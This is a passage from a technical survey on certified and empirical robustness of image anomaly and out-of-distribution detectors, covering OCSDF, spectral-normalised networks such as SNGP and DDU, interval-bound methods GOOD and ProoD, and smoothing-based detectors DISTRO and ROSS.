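Mirzaei and colleagues do not state the input size for OCSDF, but resizing the images would not change this conclusion. If they enlarged the images to 224×224 in colour before attacking them, an l∞ budget of 4/255 would allow an l2 change of up to 1,552/255, even further beyond the certified radii. Resolution matters for their tests on MVTec-AD, the collection of product photographs. OCSDF's AUROC on those images fell from 58.7% to 5.2% under PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack, with a budget of only 2/255.

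The new figures raise doubts about the original attack results. Every l∞ change of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 image at its native size is also an l2 change of at most 222/255. An l2 attack with a budget of 255/255 should therefore lower the same network's AUROC at least as much, but Béthune and colleagues measured 39.8% at that budget, compared with 31.3% in the later test. Their attack may have been too weak, or the two tests may have used different networks or input sizes. MNIST shows a similar discrepancy, but the pixel scale could explain most of it. If the original budgets refer to the scale from −1 to 1, the later attack corresponds to an l2 budget of up to 224/255, where the original results suggest an AUROC of about 72%.

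OCSDF also had a smaller advantage over Deep SVDD in the later test. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD scored 31.7% under PGD, almost the same as OCSDF, and 16.6% under AutoAttack.

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) reports PGD results for OCSDF that match the earlier ones to the first decimal on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, although it describes a much stronger attack, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. Its OCSDF results without an attack differ slightly from the earlier ones, and Deep SVDD's PGD result on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.7% to 8.7%. The attacked OCSDF figures therefore probably come from the same measurements and are not an independent replication. For AutoAttack, the paper replaced the loss that needs at least three outputs with PGD on the anomaly score.

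### Two explanations for the weak image results

Béthune and colleagues also trained OCSDF on photographs of cats and tested it with dogs as the anomalies. AUROC barely exceeded 55%, even without an attack. They suggest that the network may be unable to learn the signed distance, or that it may learn a distance that has little to do with what the photographs show. These two problems would call for different remedies.

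The slope of the trained networks is the evidence for the first cause. A perfect signed distance has a slope of 1, but on image datasets the average slope rarely exceeded 0.3. Béthune and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of building orthogonal convolutions. Layers that reduce the number of dimensions, such as the last one, can also lose part of the gradient.

A low slope makes the certificate weaker than it needs to be. If the slope were 0.3 everywhere, the certified radii would be about 3.3 times too small, because the calculation assumes the slope could be as high as 1. That would account for part of the gap between certificate and attack on CIFAR-10, where an attack with a budget of 255/255 lowered the AUROC to roughly the value certified at 36/255. But multiplying every score by 0.3 leaves their order unchanged, so a uniformly low slope cannot explain an AUROC of 57.4%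 on clean images. The network's limits could explain that AUROC only if they also distorted the order of the scores.

Newer architectures may reduce the first problem. The cosine and sine units of Kuang and colleagues, described in the previous section, usually did better than established constrained layers in classification experiments, where the network has labelled examples of every class. Those experiments don't show whether a better 1-Lipschitz network would separate cats from dogs after training on cats and artificial negatives.

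The second cause is that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so even an exact signed distance might rank them badly. The difference between datasets supports this explanation. The same architecture reached 95.5% on MNIST, where digits of the same kind often share many pixels, and 57.4% on CIFAR-10, where two pictures of a ship may share very few. Euclidean distance can work well in a suitable space, since Mirzaei and colleagues obtained 93.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images from nearest-neighbour distances on the features of an ordinary pretrained network. However, that network had learned from the large ImageNet dataset, which OCSDF was not trained on.

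The artificial negatives and the margin may also contribute. OCSDF's negatives start as random noise, and few may resemble photographs of other objects. When Béthune and colleagues altered random images until they reached the average normal score of a trained MNIST network, some turned into digits of other classes, so the network accepted too broad a region. Choosing the margin separately for each CIFAR-10 class raised the mean AUROC to 62.1%, but they left this result out of their main comparison because such tuning uses knowledge of the anomalies. A small margin suits the theorem, but a larger one makes training faster and more stable.

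Computing the nearest-neighbour distance on raw pixels would help to separate the two main causes. That score needs no network, so an AUROC close to 57% on CIFAR-10 would suggest that pixel distance is the cause, while a much higher AUROC would suggest that the network or its training is. Béthune and colleagues made this comparison on tabular data but not on images.

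## Smoothness constraints on the feature extractor

Most detectors for photographs measure distance using learned features instead of pixels, so they are vulnerable to a feature extractor that stretches distances too much or collapses them. Several detectors try to prevent both faults by limiting how much the extractor can stretch and shrink distances.

### Feature collapse

Ordinary training can produce the collapsing map described earlier, which discards the pump's second reading. Suppose the pump's two normal modes, around (0, 0) and (10, 0), are two running speeds, and the operator trains a classifier to tell them apart. The first reading is enough to do this, so the network may learn the feature φ(a, b) = a. The faulty pair (0, 4) then gets the highest possible normality score without any tampering.

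Postels, Segu and colleagues (*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2022) call feature collapse a fundamental problem of networks trained only to separate classes, because discarding much of the input can improve performance on the training data. A score computed on the collapsed features cannot recover the discarded information.

A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires, for every pair of inputs,

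K_L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − x′‖

with K_L above 0. The upper bound limits how far the features move when the input changes slightly, and therefore how fast an attacker can raise the score. The lower bound keeps distant inputs apart in feature space. The collapsing map φ(a, b) = a satisfies the upper bound with K_U = 1, but no positive K_L works for it.

### What each bound guarantees

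Let r(x) be the distance from φ(x) to the nearest stored feature vector, so the normality score is −r(x). Let D be the input-space distance from x to the nearest stored input. An attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε to x.

The nearest-neighbour distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the features, so the upper bound gives

r(x + δ) ≥ r(x) − K_U·ε

The other guarantee starts from the input. After the change, the input is still at least D − ε from every stored input, and the lower bound converts this into a feature distance:

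r(x + δ) ≥ K_L·(D − ε)

If the detector flags every input with r above T, an attack fails when ε is below (r(x) − T)/K_U or below D − T/K_L. Either condition is enough, so the builder can use the larger radius.

The map from (a, b) to (3a, b/2) has K_U = 3 and K_L = 0.5. The table shows this map applied to the original one-speed pump, with T = 0.5.

| | (0, 4) | (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Input distance D | 3 | 3 |
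| Feature distance r | 1.5 | 9 |
| Radius from the upper bound | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| Radius from the lower bound | 2 | 2 |
| Shortest successful move | 2 | 2.83 |

Each guarantee is exact for one of the readings. Moving (5, 0) towards the normal data changes the features at the fastest possible rate, as the upper bound assumes, while moving (0, 4) changes them at the slowest possible rate.

The upper-bound guarantee requires the feature distance of a particular input and is most useful when that distance is large and the budget is small. The lower-bound guarantee requires only D, so it covers every anomaly at distance D, including those not yet run through the network. It also weakens more slowly as the budget grows, but it guarantees nothing unless T is smaller than K_L·D.

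That condition is hard to meet. A normal input at distance d from the stored data can have a feature distance of up to K_U·d, so a builder must set T to K_U·d to guarantee that the detector accepts all such inputs. The lower bound then guarantees detection only for anomalies more than K_U/K_L times as far from the stored data as those normal inputs, which is six times as far for the map in the table.

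Later processing can also remove the lower bound. For example, Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, which maps all vectors that point in the same direction to a single point.

### Spectral normalisation in residual networks

An ordinary ReLU layer has no positive K_L, because it turns all negative values into zero. Residual networks, or ResNets, are built from blocks that add their input back to what they compute:

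h(x) = x + g(x)

Suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1. For two inputs a distance of 1 apart, the outputs of g differ by at most α, so the outputs of the whole block are between 1 − α and 1 + α apart. After n blocks, the factors multiply to (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. For ten blocks:

| α | Smallest scaling, K_L | Largest scaling, K_U | K_U/K_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
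| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

At α = 0.5, a feature-distance gap of 2 gives a certified radius of about 0.035, and the lower bound guarantees only a thousandth of the original distance. At α = 0.9, both bounds still hold but are too loose to be of practical use. A trained network may distort distances much less than these worst cases, but the constraint does not guarantee it.

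Spectral normalisation is the usual way to limit α. At each training step, it estimates the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix. If the estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient c, it scales the matrix down so that the estimate equals c. α is then at most c for a block whose g is one linear layer followed by ReLU, and at most c² if g contains two such layers.

Power iteration approaches a layer's true spectral norm from below, so the layer can end up slightly over the limit. Convolutions need further approximations. A certificate therefore requires a reliable upper bound computed from the final weights.

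### DUQ, SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Three well-known detectors rely on these ideas. Each needs only one network and was designed to estimate a classifier's uncertainty, which serves as an OOD score with the sign reversed.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (**DUQ**; van Amersfoort et al., 2020) keeps one centre per class in feature space and scores an input by its distance to the closest centre. A two-sided gradient penalty during training pushes the length of the network's gradient towards a target value. This discourages both very steep and very flat functions, but it is only a penalty on the training inputs and does not guarantee any bounds on the gradient elsewhere. Even a perfectly satisfied penalty would not rule out collapse. For example, the gradient of φ(a, b) = a has length 1 everywhere, although the map ignores b.

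DUQ is also hard to train. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 and blame noisy class centres. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but suggests the gradient penalty may be the cause. In that paper, training succeeded after a switch to spectral normalisation, which supports the gradient penalty explanation, though it also took careful tuning.

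*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces **SNGP**, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the residual blocks and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows as features move away from the training data. It approximates the Gaussian process with 1,024 random cosine functions to keep the computation manageable. A certificate for SNGP would need a bound on this last layer as well as on the extractor.

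Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. Their formal definition, oddly, uses the average squared distance to that data. Under this definition, a model of the two-speed pump would be least uncertain halfway between the two speeds. The Gaussian process avoids this because the influence of each training point fades with distance.

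In **Deep Deterministic Uncertainty** (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) keep the spectral normalisation but drop the special output layer. They train an ordinary classifier, fit one Gaussian per class to its features and use the combined density as the score. This resembles the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, except that each class has its own covariance matrix. Where a standard ResNet shrinks the image, its shortcut keeps one pixel from each 2×2 patch and ignores the other three. DDU averages all four instead.

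Their comparison used a Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The table gives AUROC on unaltered OOD images.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's uncertainty | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

DUQ does worse than the ordinary classifier on all three datasets, so a smoothness penalty does not always improve detection. SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, so the gap of almost four points between them on SVHN must have another cause, most likely the score.

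Liu and colleagues tested the effect of spectral normalisation by training the Gaussian process model with and without it. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC for detecting chatbot requests outside the bot's services from 94.1% to 96.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it raised the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher is also better, from 74.6% to 80.1%. Spectral normalisation seems to help detect natural anomalies, at least in these networks.

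### Coefficients above 1

The residual-block argument gives a positive K_L only when α is below 1, but the limits used in practice have been looser. Liu and colleagues report that convolutional layers needed a looser bound for the best performance. Mukhoti and colleagues chose c = 3 by cross-validation for their experiments on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous ones.

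If each of ten blocks has α = 3, K_U is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the lower bound is no longer guaranteed. A block can collapse distinct inputs even at α = 1. For example, a block with g(a, b) = (0, −b) maps (a, b) to (a, 0), so inputs that differ only in b become identical. Spectral normalisation with c = 3 does not change this block, because the spectral norm of g is only 1.

A coefficient above 1 does not show that collapse occurs. If g(x) = 3x, the block multiplies every distance by 4 and keeps distinct inputs apart. Liu and colleagues point out that α < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, and suggest that another mechanism may preserve distances. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also changes each block's constant. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the 2022 SNGP paper, still treats the role of the bi-Lipschitz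 condition in high dimensions as a matter for discussion.

Reducing the number of dimensions creates a separate problem at any value of the coefficient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the Wide ResNet in these experiments produces 640 features. No continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one can give every possible image different features. Liu and colleagues note that a network can still approximately preserve distances after a large reduction, but such results concern limited sets of points, like natural images, and an attacker may use an image outside that set.

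A strong guarantee also conflicts with useful features. If K_U/K_L is close to 1, feature distances must closely follow pixel distances, which are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. A larger ratio lets the network learn a better measure of similarity, but the lower-bound guarantee then covers only anomalies that are much further away than normal inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads to meaningful distances, because it suppresses meaningless pixel changes and preserves meaningful ones. However, spectral normalisation applies the same two limits to every direction in pixel space, so the network has to learn from the training data which changes are meaningful.

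*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that small Lipschitz constants themselves increase feature collapse, because a function with a small constant, applied to Gaussian inputs, gives outputs concentrated around their mean. The outputs do concentrate, but shrinking all features equally has the same effect and changes no decision once the threshold is rescaled, so the ratio of K_U to K_L matters more than K_U alone.

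Newer designs control both constants directly. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) compares such a network with SNGP on two crescent-shaped groups of points, holding both networks to the same bounds of 0.73 and 1.33 (three residual layers, α = 0.1). SNGP does not fully separate the OOD points from the training data. The paper attributes this to SNGP's loose Lipschitz bound, since the actual network uses too little of the permitted range. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) adds a similar network to DUQ and finds that the region of high confidence shrinks around the training data. These designs could supply the constants that the two guarantees need, but good results on toy data do not show that the certified radii would be useful for photographs.

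### Do stronger constraints give more distance awareness?

If the constraints work as intended, strengthening them should improve the uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues tested this by training DUQ, SNGP and DDU on MNIST with different constraint strengths. They rotated the test digits in steps of 20 degrees up to 180 and measured how well each model's uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

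The correlation between the strength of the constraint and this measure was 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. For comparison, it was 0.76 for MIR, which prevents collapse by requiring the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the input. Postels and colleagues conclude that the strength of distance-based constraints does not correlate strongly with either OOD detection or the quality of the uncertainty estimates, although the correlation for DUQ was strong and in the wrong direction.

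They suggest that the constraints fail to help because l2 distance has little meaning for images. Their experiment cannot confirm this, since it used a small network whose first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 100. No positive lower bound K_L can hold across that layer for all inputs, so the models were probably not bi-Lipschitz at any constraint strength. The result is evidence against the constraints as used in practice, but weaker evidence about a network that satisfies both bounds.

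The evidence on natural anomalies is mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP, trained on images of blood cells and of amyloid plaques, assigned higher uncertainty to images from other datasets. The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats Postels and colleagues' warning that such estimates depend heavily on architecture and training choices.

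### Direct attacks

None of these results measures resistance to evasion. Tests on natural anomalies measure average performance on unmodified images, while an attacker searches for the worst case within a perturbation budget. Preventing feature collapse can improve the average even if the score still changes so sharply that a small perturbation can hide almost any anomaly.

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked DUQ, SNGP and DUE. DUE is related to SNGP and also uses spectral normalisation, but approximates the Gaussian process differently. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and took OOD images from SVHN. The attack takes ten gradient steps to increase the model's confidence in the class it initially predicts. The detector flags any image whose confidence is below 0.9. The table gives the share of OOD images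 flagged.

| Detector | No attack | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Zeng and colleagues do not name the norm, but the attack steps by the sign of the gradient, so the perturbation sizes are presumably measured in the l∞ norm. If so, 0.016 corresponds to about 4/255. A perturbation of this size defeated SNGP almost completely, even though SNGP had performed well on unaltered SVHN images.

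DUE's apparent robustness is doubtful. The share of images it flagged rose slightly between the two largest budgets. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the attack must have missed some successful changes. On models trained on MNIST, with letters as the OOD images and a budget of 0.1, the share of images flagged fell from 69% to 1% for DUE and from 80% to 17% for SNGP. Those models used LeNet-5, which has no residual connections, so spectral normalisation gave no lower bound even in principle.

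The DUQ figures also need care, because Zeng and colleagues rescaled outputs that were not probabilities to add up to 1. For DUQ, this discards the absolute distance to the class centres and keeps only how close the input is to each centre relative to the others, so the attack targeted a modified score. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) also attacked DUQ with OOD inputs and found that small changes quickly degraded its uncertainty estimates, though larger ones did not destroy them entirely.

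The constraints, as implemented, did not protect the detectors from these attacks. The results do not show whether spectral normalisation made evasion harder, because Zeng and colleagues did not attack the same networks without it. They also do not report the normalisation coefficient, which is needed to compare the attacks with any guarantee.

Razzaq and Zhao (2026) make a stronger claim from a test outside image recognition. In *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, they estimate bearing wear from vibration signals, using a version of SNGP that also penalises predictions inconsistent with a physical model of wear. They altered OOD signals with a single gradient step of size 0.01, 0.5 or 1.0 and report that both the predictions and the uncertainty stayed stable, which they credit to spectral normalisation and the physical model.

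Stable predictions are useful for estimating wear, but this was not an evasion test, because Razzaq and Zhao do not describe the attack as designed to lower the uncertainty. A single step is also a weak search. If a change of 1.0 is large on the scale of their inputs, a distance-aware model should usually become more uncertain as the signal moves away from the training data. In that case, uncertainty that barely changes may mean that the model is not detecting the shift.

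## Guarantees from interval bounds and random smoothing

Interval bound propagation and random smoothing can also give guarantees without a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Interval bound propagation bounds how far each value inside the network can move when the input changes by at most ε. Random smoothing scores many noisy copies of an input and combines the results into a score that can change only slowly as the input changes.

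### Interval bounds through one layer

Suppose that a small network looks for high values of the pump's second reading. From a reading (a, b) it computes

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), s = 3 − (h₁ + h₂)/2

and the detector flags any reading with s below 0. The faulty reading (0, 4) gives h₁ = h₂ = 4, so it scores −1.

With an l∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can move a to any value from −0.4 to 0.4 and b to any value from 3.6 to 4.4. The sum a + b then lies between 3.2 and 4.8, and so does h₁, because ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. The difference b − a has the same range, from 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 to 4.4 + 0.4 = 4.8, and so does h₂. The score is highest when h₁ and h₂ are lowest, so it cannot exceed 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, and no attack within this budget gets the reading accepted.

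For a layer with weights W and biases c, the general rule is

upper bound = ReLU(W₊ · upper input + W₋ · lower input + c)

where W₊ contains the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones. Swapping the two inputs gives the lower bound. Applying the rule layer by layer takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

The resulting bound is valid but loose. In the example, h₁ reaches its minimum only at a = −0.4 and h₂ only at a = 0.4, so no reading minimizes both. The two units add up to 2b, so the score is 3 − b and cannot exceed −0.6. The interval certificate stops working at a budget of 0.5, although a successful attack needs a budget of 1. The bounds get looser with depth, and for an ordinary deep network they are usually useless.

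### GOOD

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) make the bounds useful by training the network to keep them tight. Their method, GOOD, uses a classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class, as the normality score.

Interval bounds limit how far the raw output for one class can exceed the output for another. If that limit is d for every pair of ten classes, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵈ). This is 10% (complete uncertainty) with d = 0 and 23% with d = 1. GOOD trains on normal images with the usual classification loss, and on unrelated images with a loss that lowers the upper bound on confidence across all changes within the attack budget. The unrelated images come from a collection of 50 million small photographs. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a GOOD model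 trained on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to stay below 22.7% if no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

Some of the 50 million photographs show the same kinds of object as the normal data, even after filtering, so forcing low confidence around them also lowers confidence on normal images. The GOOD₈₀ variant therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of unrelated images in each batch with the lowest bounds. GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all the unrelated images.

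The table gives AUROC when the attacker can change only anomalies. All budgets are in l∞ on a scale from 0 to 1. "Certified" AUROC, which the papers call guaranteed AUC, is the lower bound from the intervals.

| Normal data and model | Budget | Anomalies | No attack | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
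| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The SVHN result is close to perfect, and the true worst case is known to within a third of a percentage point. For handwritten letters, the worst case could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, GOOD₁₀₀'s certified AUROC is only slightly above chance, and it scores more than 14 points lower than an ordinary network on unaltered anomalies. The budget of 0.01 is small, at about 2.6/255.

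Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that GOOD hardly reduces classification accuracy. GOOD₈₀ labels 90.1% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, as does an ordinary network of the same design. A classifier trained with interval bounds to protect its labels reached only 71.2% at a budget of 2/255. However, GOOD needs a fairly shallow network to keep the intervals tight, and a standard ResNet-18 reaches about 95%.

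### ProoD

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this loss of accuracy by certifying a separate network. Their method, ProoD, adds a small discriminator to an ordinary classifier. The discriminator has five layers and estimates the probability p that an image belongs to the normal data. With K classes, ProoD gives each class the probability

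p · (the classifier's probability for that class) + (1 − p)/K

If interval bounds show that the discriminator's output p stays below 0.2 for every perturbation within the budget, the confidence in any of the ten classes cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. This holds even if the attacker drives the classifier to 100% confidence. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, so the classifier can be any network.

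The same formula caps the confidence on normal images, which makes detection worse when p is too low. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output before converting it to a probability. Setting Δ = 3 multiplies the odds that an image is normal by 20. This raises the bound on p from 0.2 to 0.83 and the confidence bound from 0.28 to 0.85. A larger Δ improves detection when there is no attack but weakens the guarantee, as the table shows for an l∞ budget of 0.01.

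| Normal data | Anomalies | Discriminator alone, no attack | Discriminator alone, certified | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 72.6% | 65.6% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 61.0% | 58.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 81.5% | 76.8% | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 92.8% | 89.3% | 99.8% | 67.4% |

ProoD classified CIFAR-10 with 94.99% accuracy, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network, and CIFAR-100 with 77.16%, compared with 77.38%. The title's claim of "almost for free" therefore holds for accuracy, but the guarantee is modest. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it is far below the 50% that a constant score would achieve.

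Attacks lowered ProoD's AUROC to within 1.4 points of the certified value on every test, so better verification software could raise the certified value by at most that much. A larger improvement would require a more robust network. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no method at the time could give a useful bound on FPR95 under attack.

### Confidence instead of distance

GOOD and ProoD certify a classifier's confidence, so their guarantees do not extend to a score that measures distance from the normal data. Training them also requires a large collection of unrelated images, whereas a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score needs only normal data.

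Interval bounds could in principle also provide a guarantee for a nearest-neighbour score. They give a range for each feature of the altered input, and these ranges form a box in feature space. The distance from the box to the nearest stored vector is a lower bound on the nearest-neighbour distance under attack. If the box contains a stored vector, the bound is 0, so the builder would have to train the feature extractor to keep the boxes small.

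ProoD resembles a distance score in one respect, because its confidence falls towards 1/K as an input moves ever further from the origin. An ordinary ReLU network almost always becomes fully confident instead. This difference matters little for images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

### Median smoothing

Random smoothing treats the score as a black box, so it can protect a nearest-neighbour distance on vision transformer features as easily as a classifier's confidence. In median smoothing, the detector makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and reports the median of the copies' scores.

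A change to the input that is small relative to the noise barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies. The standard bound appears in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026). If an event has probability p among the noisy copies, then after an l2 change of size ε its probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

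The limit on the median follows. Let q be the Φ(ε/σ) percentile of the original noisy scores, so a noisy score is at or below q with probability Φ(ε/σ). After the change, this probability is at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2, so the new median cannot exceed q. By the same argument, it cannot fall below the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the original scores, which gives the guarantee against false alarms.

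Suppose a detector flags inputs whose median noisy score is below −2, and an anomaly's noisy scores have a median of −3, a 69th percentile of −2.4 and an 84th percentile of −1.8. An attack of size σ/2 can raise the median to at most the 69th percentile, so the detector still flags the anomaly. An attack of size σ can raise it to at most the 84th percentile, which is above −2, so detection is no longer guaranteed.

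The detector has to estimate these percentiles from a finite number of copies. The table gives the smallest number of copies for which the highest sampled score is at or above the required percentile with 99.9% probability.

| ε/σ | Percentile that limits the median | Noisy copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 19 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 40 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 301 |
| 3 | 99.87 | 5,114 |

More noise makes ε/σ smaller and the guarantee stronger, but hides the differences between normal inputs and anomalies. The guarantee applies to the exact median over all possible noise, which the detector can only estimate.

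### DISTRO

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) combines noise with the interval certificate from ProoD. Its detector, DISTRO, places a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of ProoD's classifier. DISTRO adds noise to the input image, removes it in a single step and classifies the result. It then combines the classifier's output with that of ProoD's discriminator, using the same formula as before.

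The table compares the two detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and an l∞ budget of 0.01, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no attack | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| AUROC, attacked | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| AUROC, certified | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| FPR95, attacked | 86.5% | 34.6% |
| FPR95, certified | 100% | 100% |

The l∞ guarantee stays the same because it comes entirely from the discriminator. The improvement under attack is large, but no proof guarantees it. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so a stronger attack might remove part of the improvement. In their table, GOOD₈₀ has a certified FPR95 of 72.5%, which shows that a bound below 100% was possible. However, a bound that allows almost three quarters of the anomalies through has little practical value.

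Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" l2 AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO and 52.4% for ProoD. They average the classifier's confidence over 10,000 noisy copies of each input and apply a Lipschitz bound to the average. The resulting AUROC counts any certified radius above 0, so it has no fixed budget and is not a certified AUROC in the sense used here. An input with an average confidence below 50% falls outside their theorem and gets a score of 0. For an anomaly, that is the best possible score for the detector, even though an attacker might still be able to raise the confidence. Where the theorem does apply, the bound soon becomes meaningless, since an average confidence of 70% already gives an upper bound of 112%.

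The l2 figure can be misleading. ATOM reaches 97.2% on this measure, but an l∞ attack of size 0.01 lowers its AUROC to 44.7%.

### ROSS

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, applies median smoothing to existing OOD scores without retraining the network. It also uses the spread of the noisy scores:

1. Make 25 copies of the input with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and compute the base score of each.
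2. Take the median M of the 25 scores, and the median absolute deviation D, which is the median of their distances from M.
3. If M is below a cut-off T, report M. Separate normal images determine T, which 95% of their medians exceed.
4. If M is above T, report T + (M − T)(1 + 0.05/D).

With T = 2 and M = 3, the final score is 4 if D is 0.05 and 3.1 if D is 0.5. The bonus is therefore larger when the score is steadier.

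The bonus never moves an input across T, so at a threshold of T, ROSS accepts the same inputs as the median alone. Yet for GEN, a base score computed from the spread of the class probabilities, Stoica and colleagues report an FPR95 of 45.8% with ROSS and 53.8% with the median alone. The gap presumably arose because T was lower than the threshold that accepted 95% of the test images.

Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255. One of the base scores, fDBD, estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries, on the assumption that anomalies lie closer to them. Under evasion attacks, its AUROC was 17.9% alone and 58.8% with ROSS. Under false-alarm attacks, it was 35.5% alone and 59.1% with ROSS. Even with ROSS, 82.0% of the attacked anomalies passed as normal at the FPR95 threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data,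 ROSS raised the AUROC of fDBD under evasion from 11.0% to 44.7%, which is still below chance.

The next table shows the cost of the noise for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10.

| Noise σ | AUROC, no attack | FPR95, no attack | AUROC, evasion at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 32.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 36.1% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 82.1% | 50.5% |

At σ = 0.1, the share of unaltered anomalies that pass rises from about a third to almost half, so Stoica and colleagues understate the loss when they call it minimal. At σ = 0.25, the noise is so strong that the detector is barely better than chance even without an attack.

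### What the median bound guarantees for ROSS

At the threshold T, ROSS depends only on the median, so the bound on the median applies to it directly. An l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which makes ε/σ about 17. The percentile that bounds the median is then so close to 100 that estimating it would take around 10⁶⁸ noisy copies, whereas ROSS uses 25.

Stoica and colleagues do not state whether they add the noise before or after standardising the pixel values, but the guarantee is useless in both cases. The calculation above assumes they add it before, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they add it afterwards, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, ε/σ is about 70.

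With 25 copies and σ = 0.1, the highest sampled score is a reliable limit only for l2 changes up to 0.07, which corresponds to an l∞ budget of about a third of one colour step. Reducing ε/σ to 1 at 8/255 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.74, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Any protection that ROSS gives at 8/255 therefore has to be tested with attacks.

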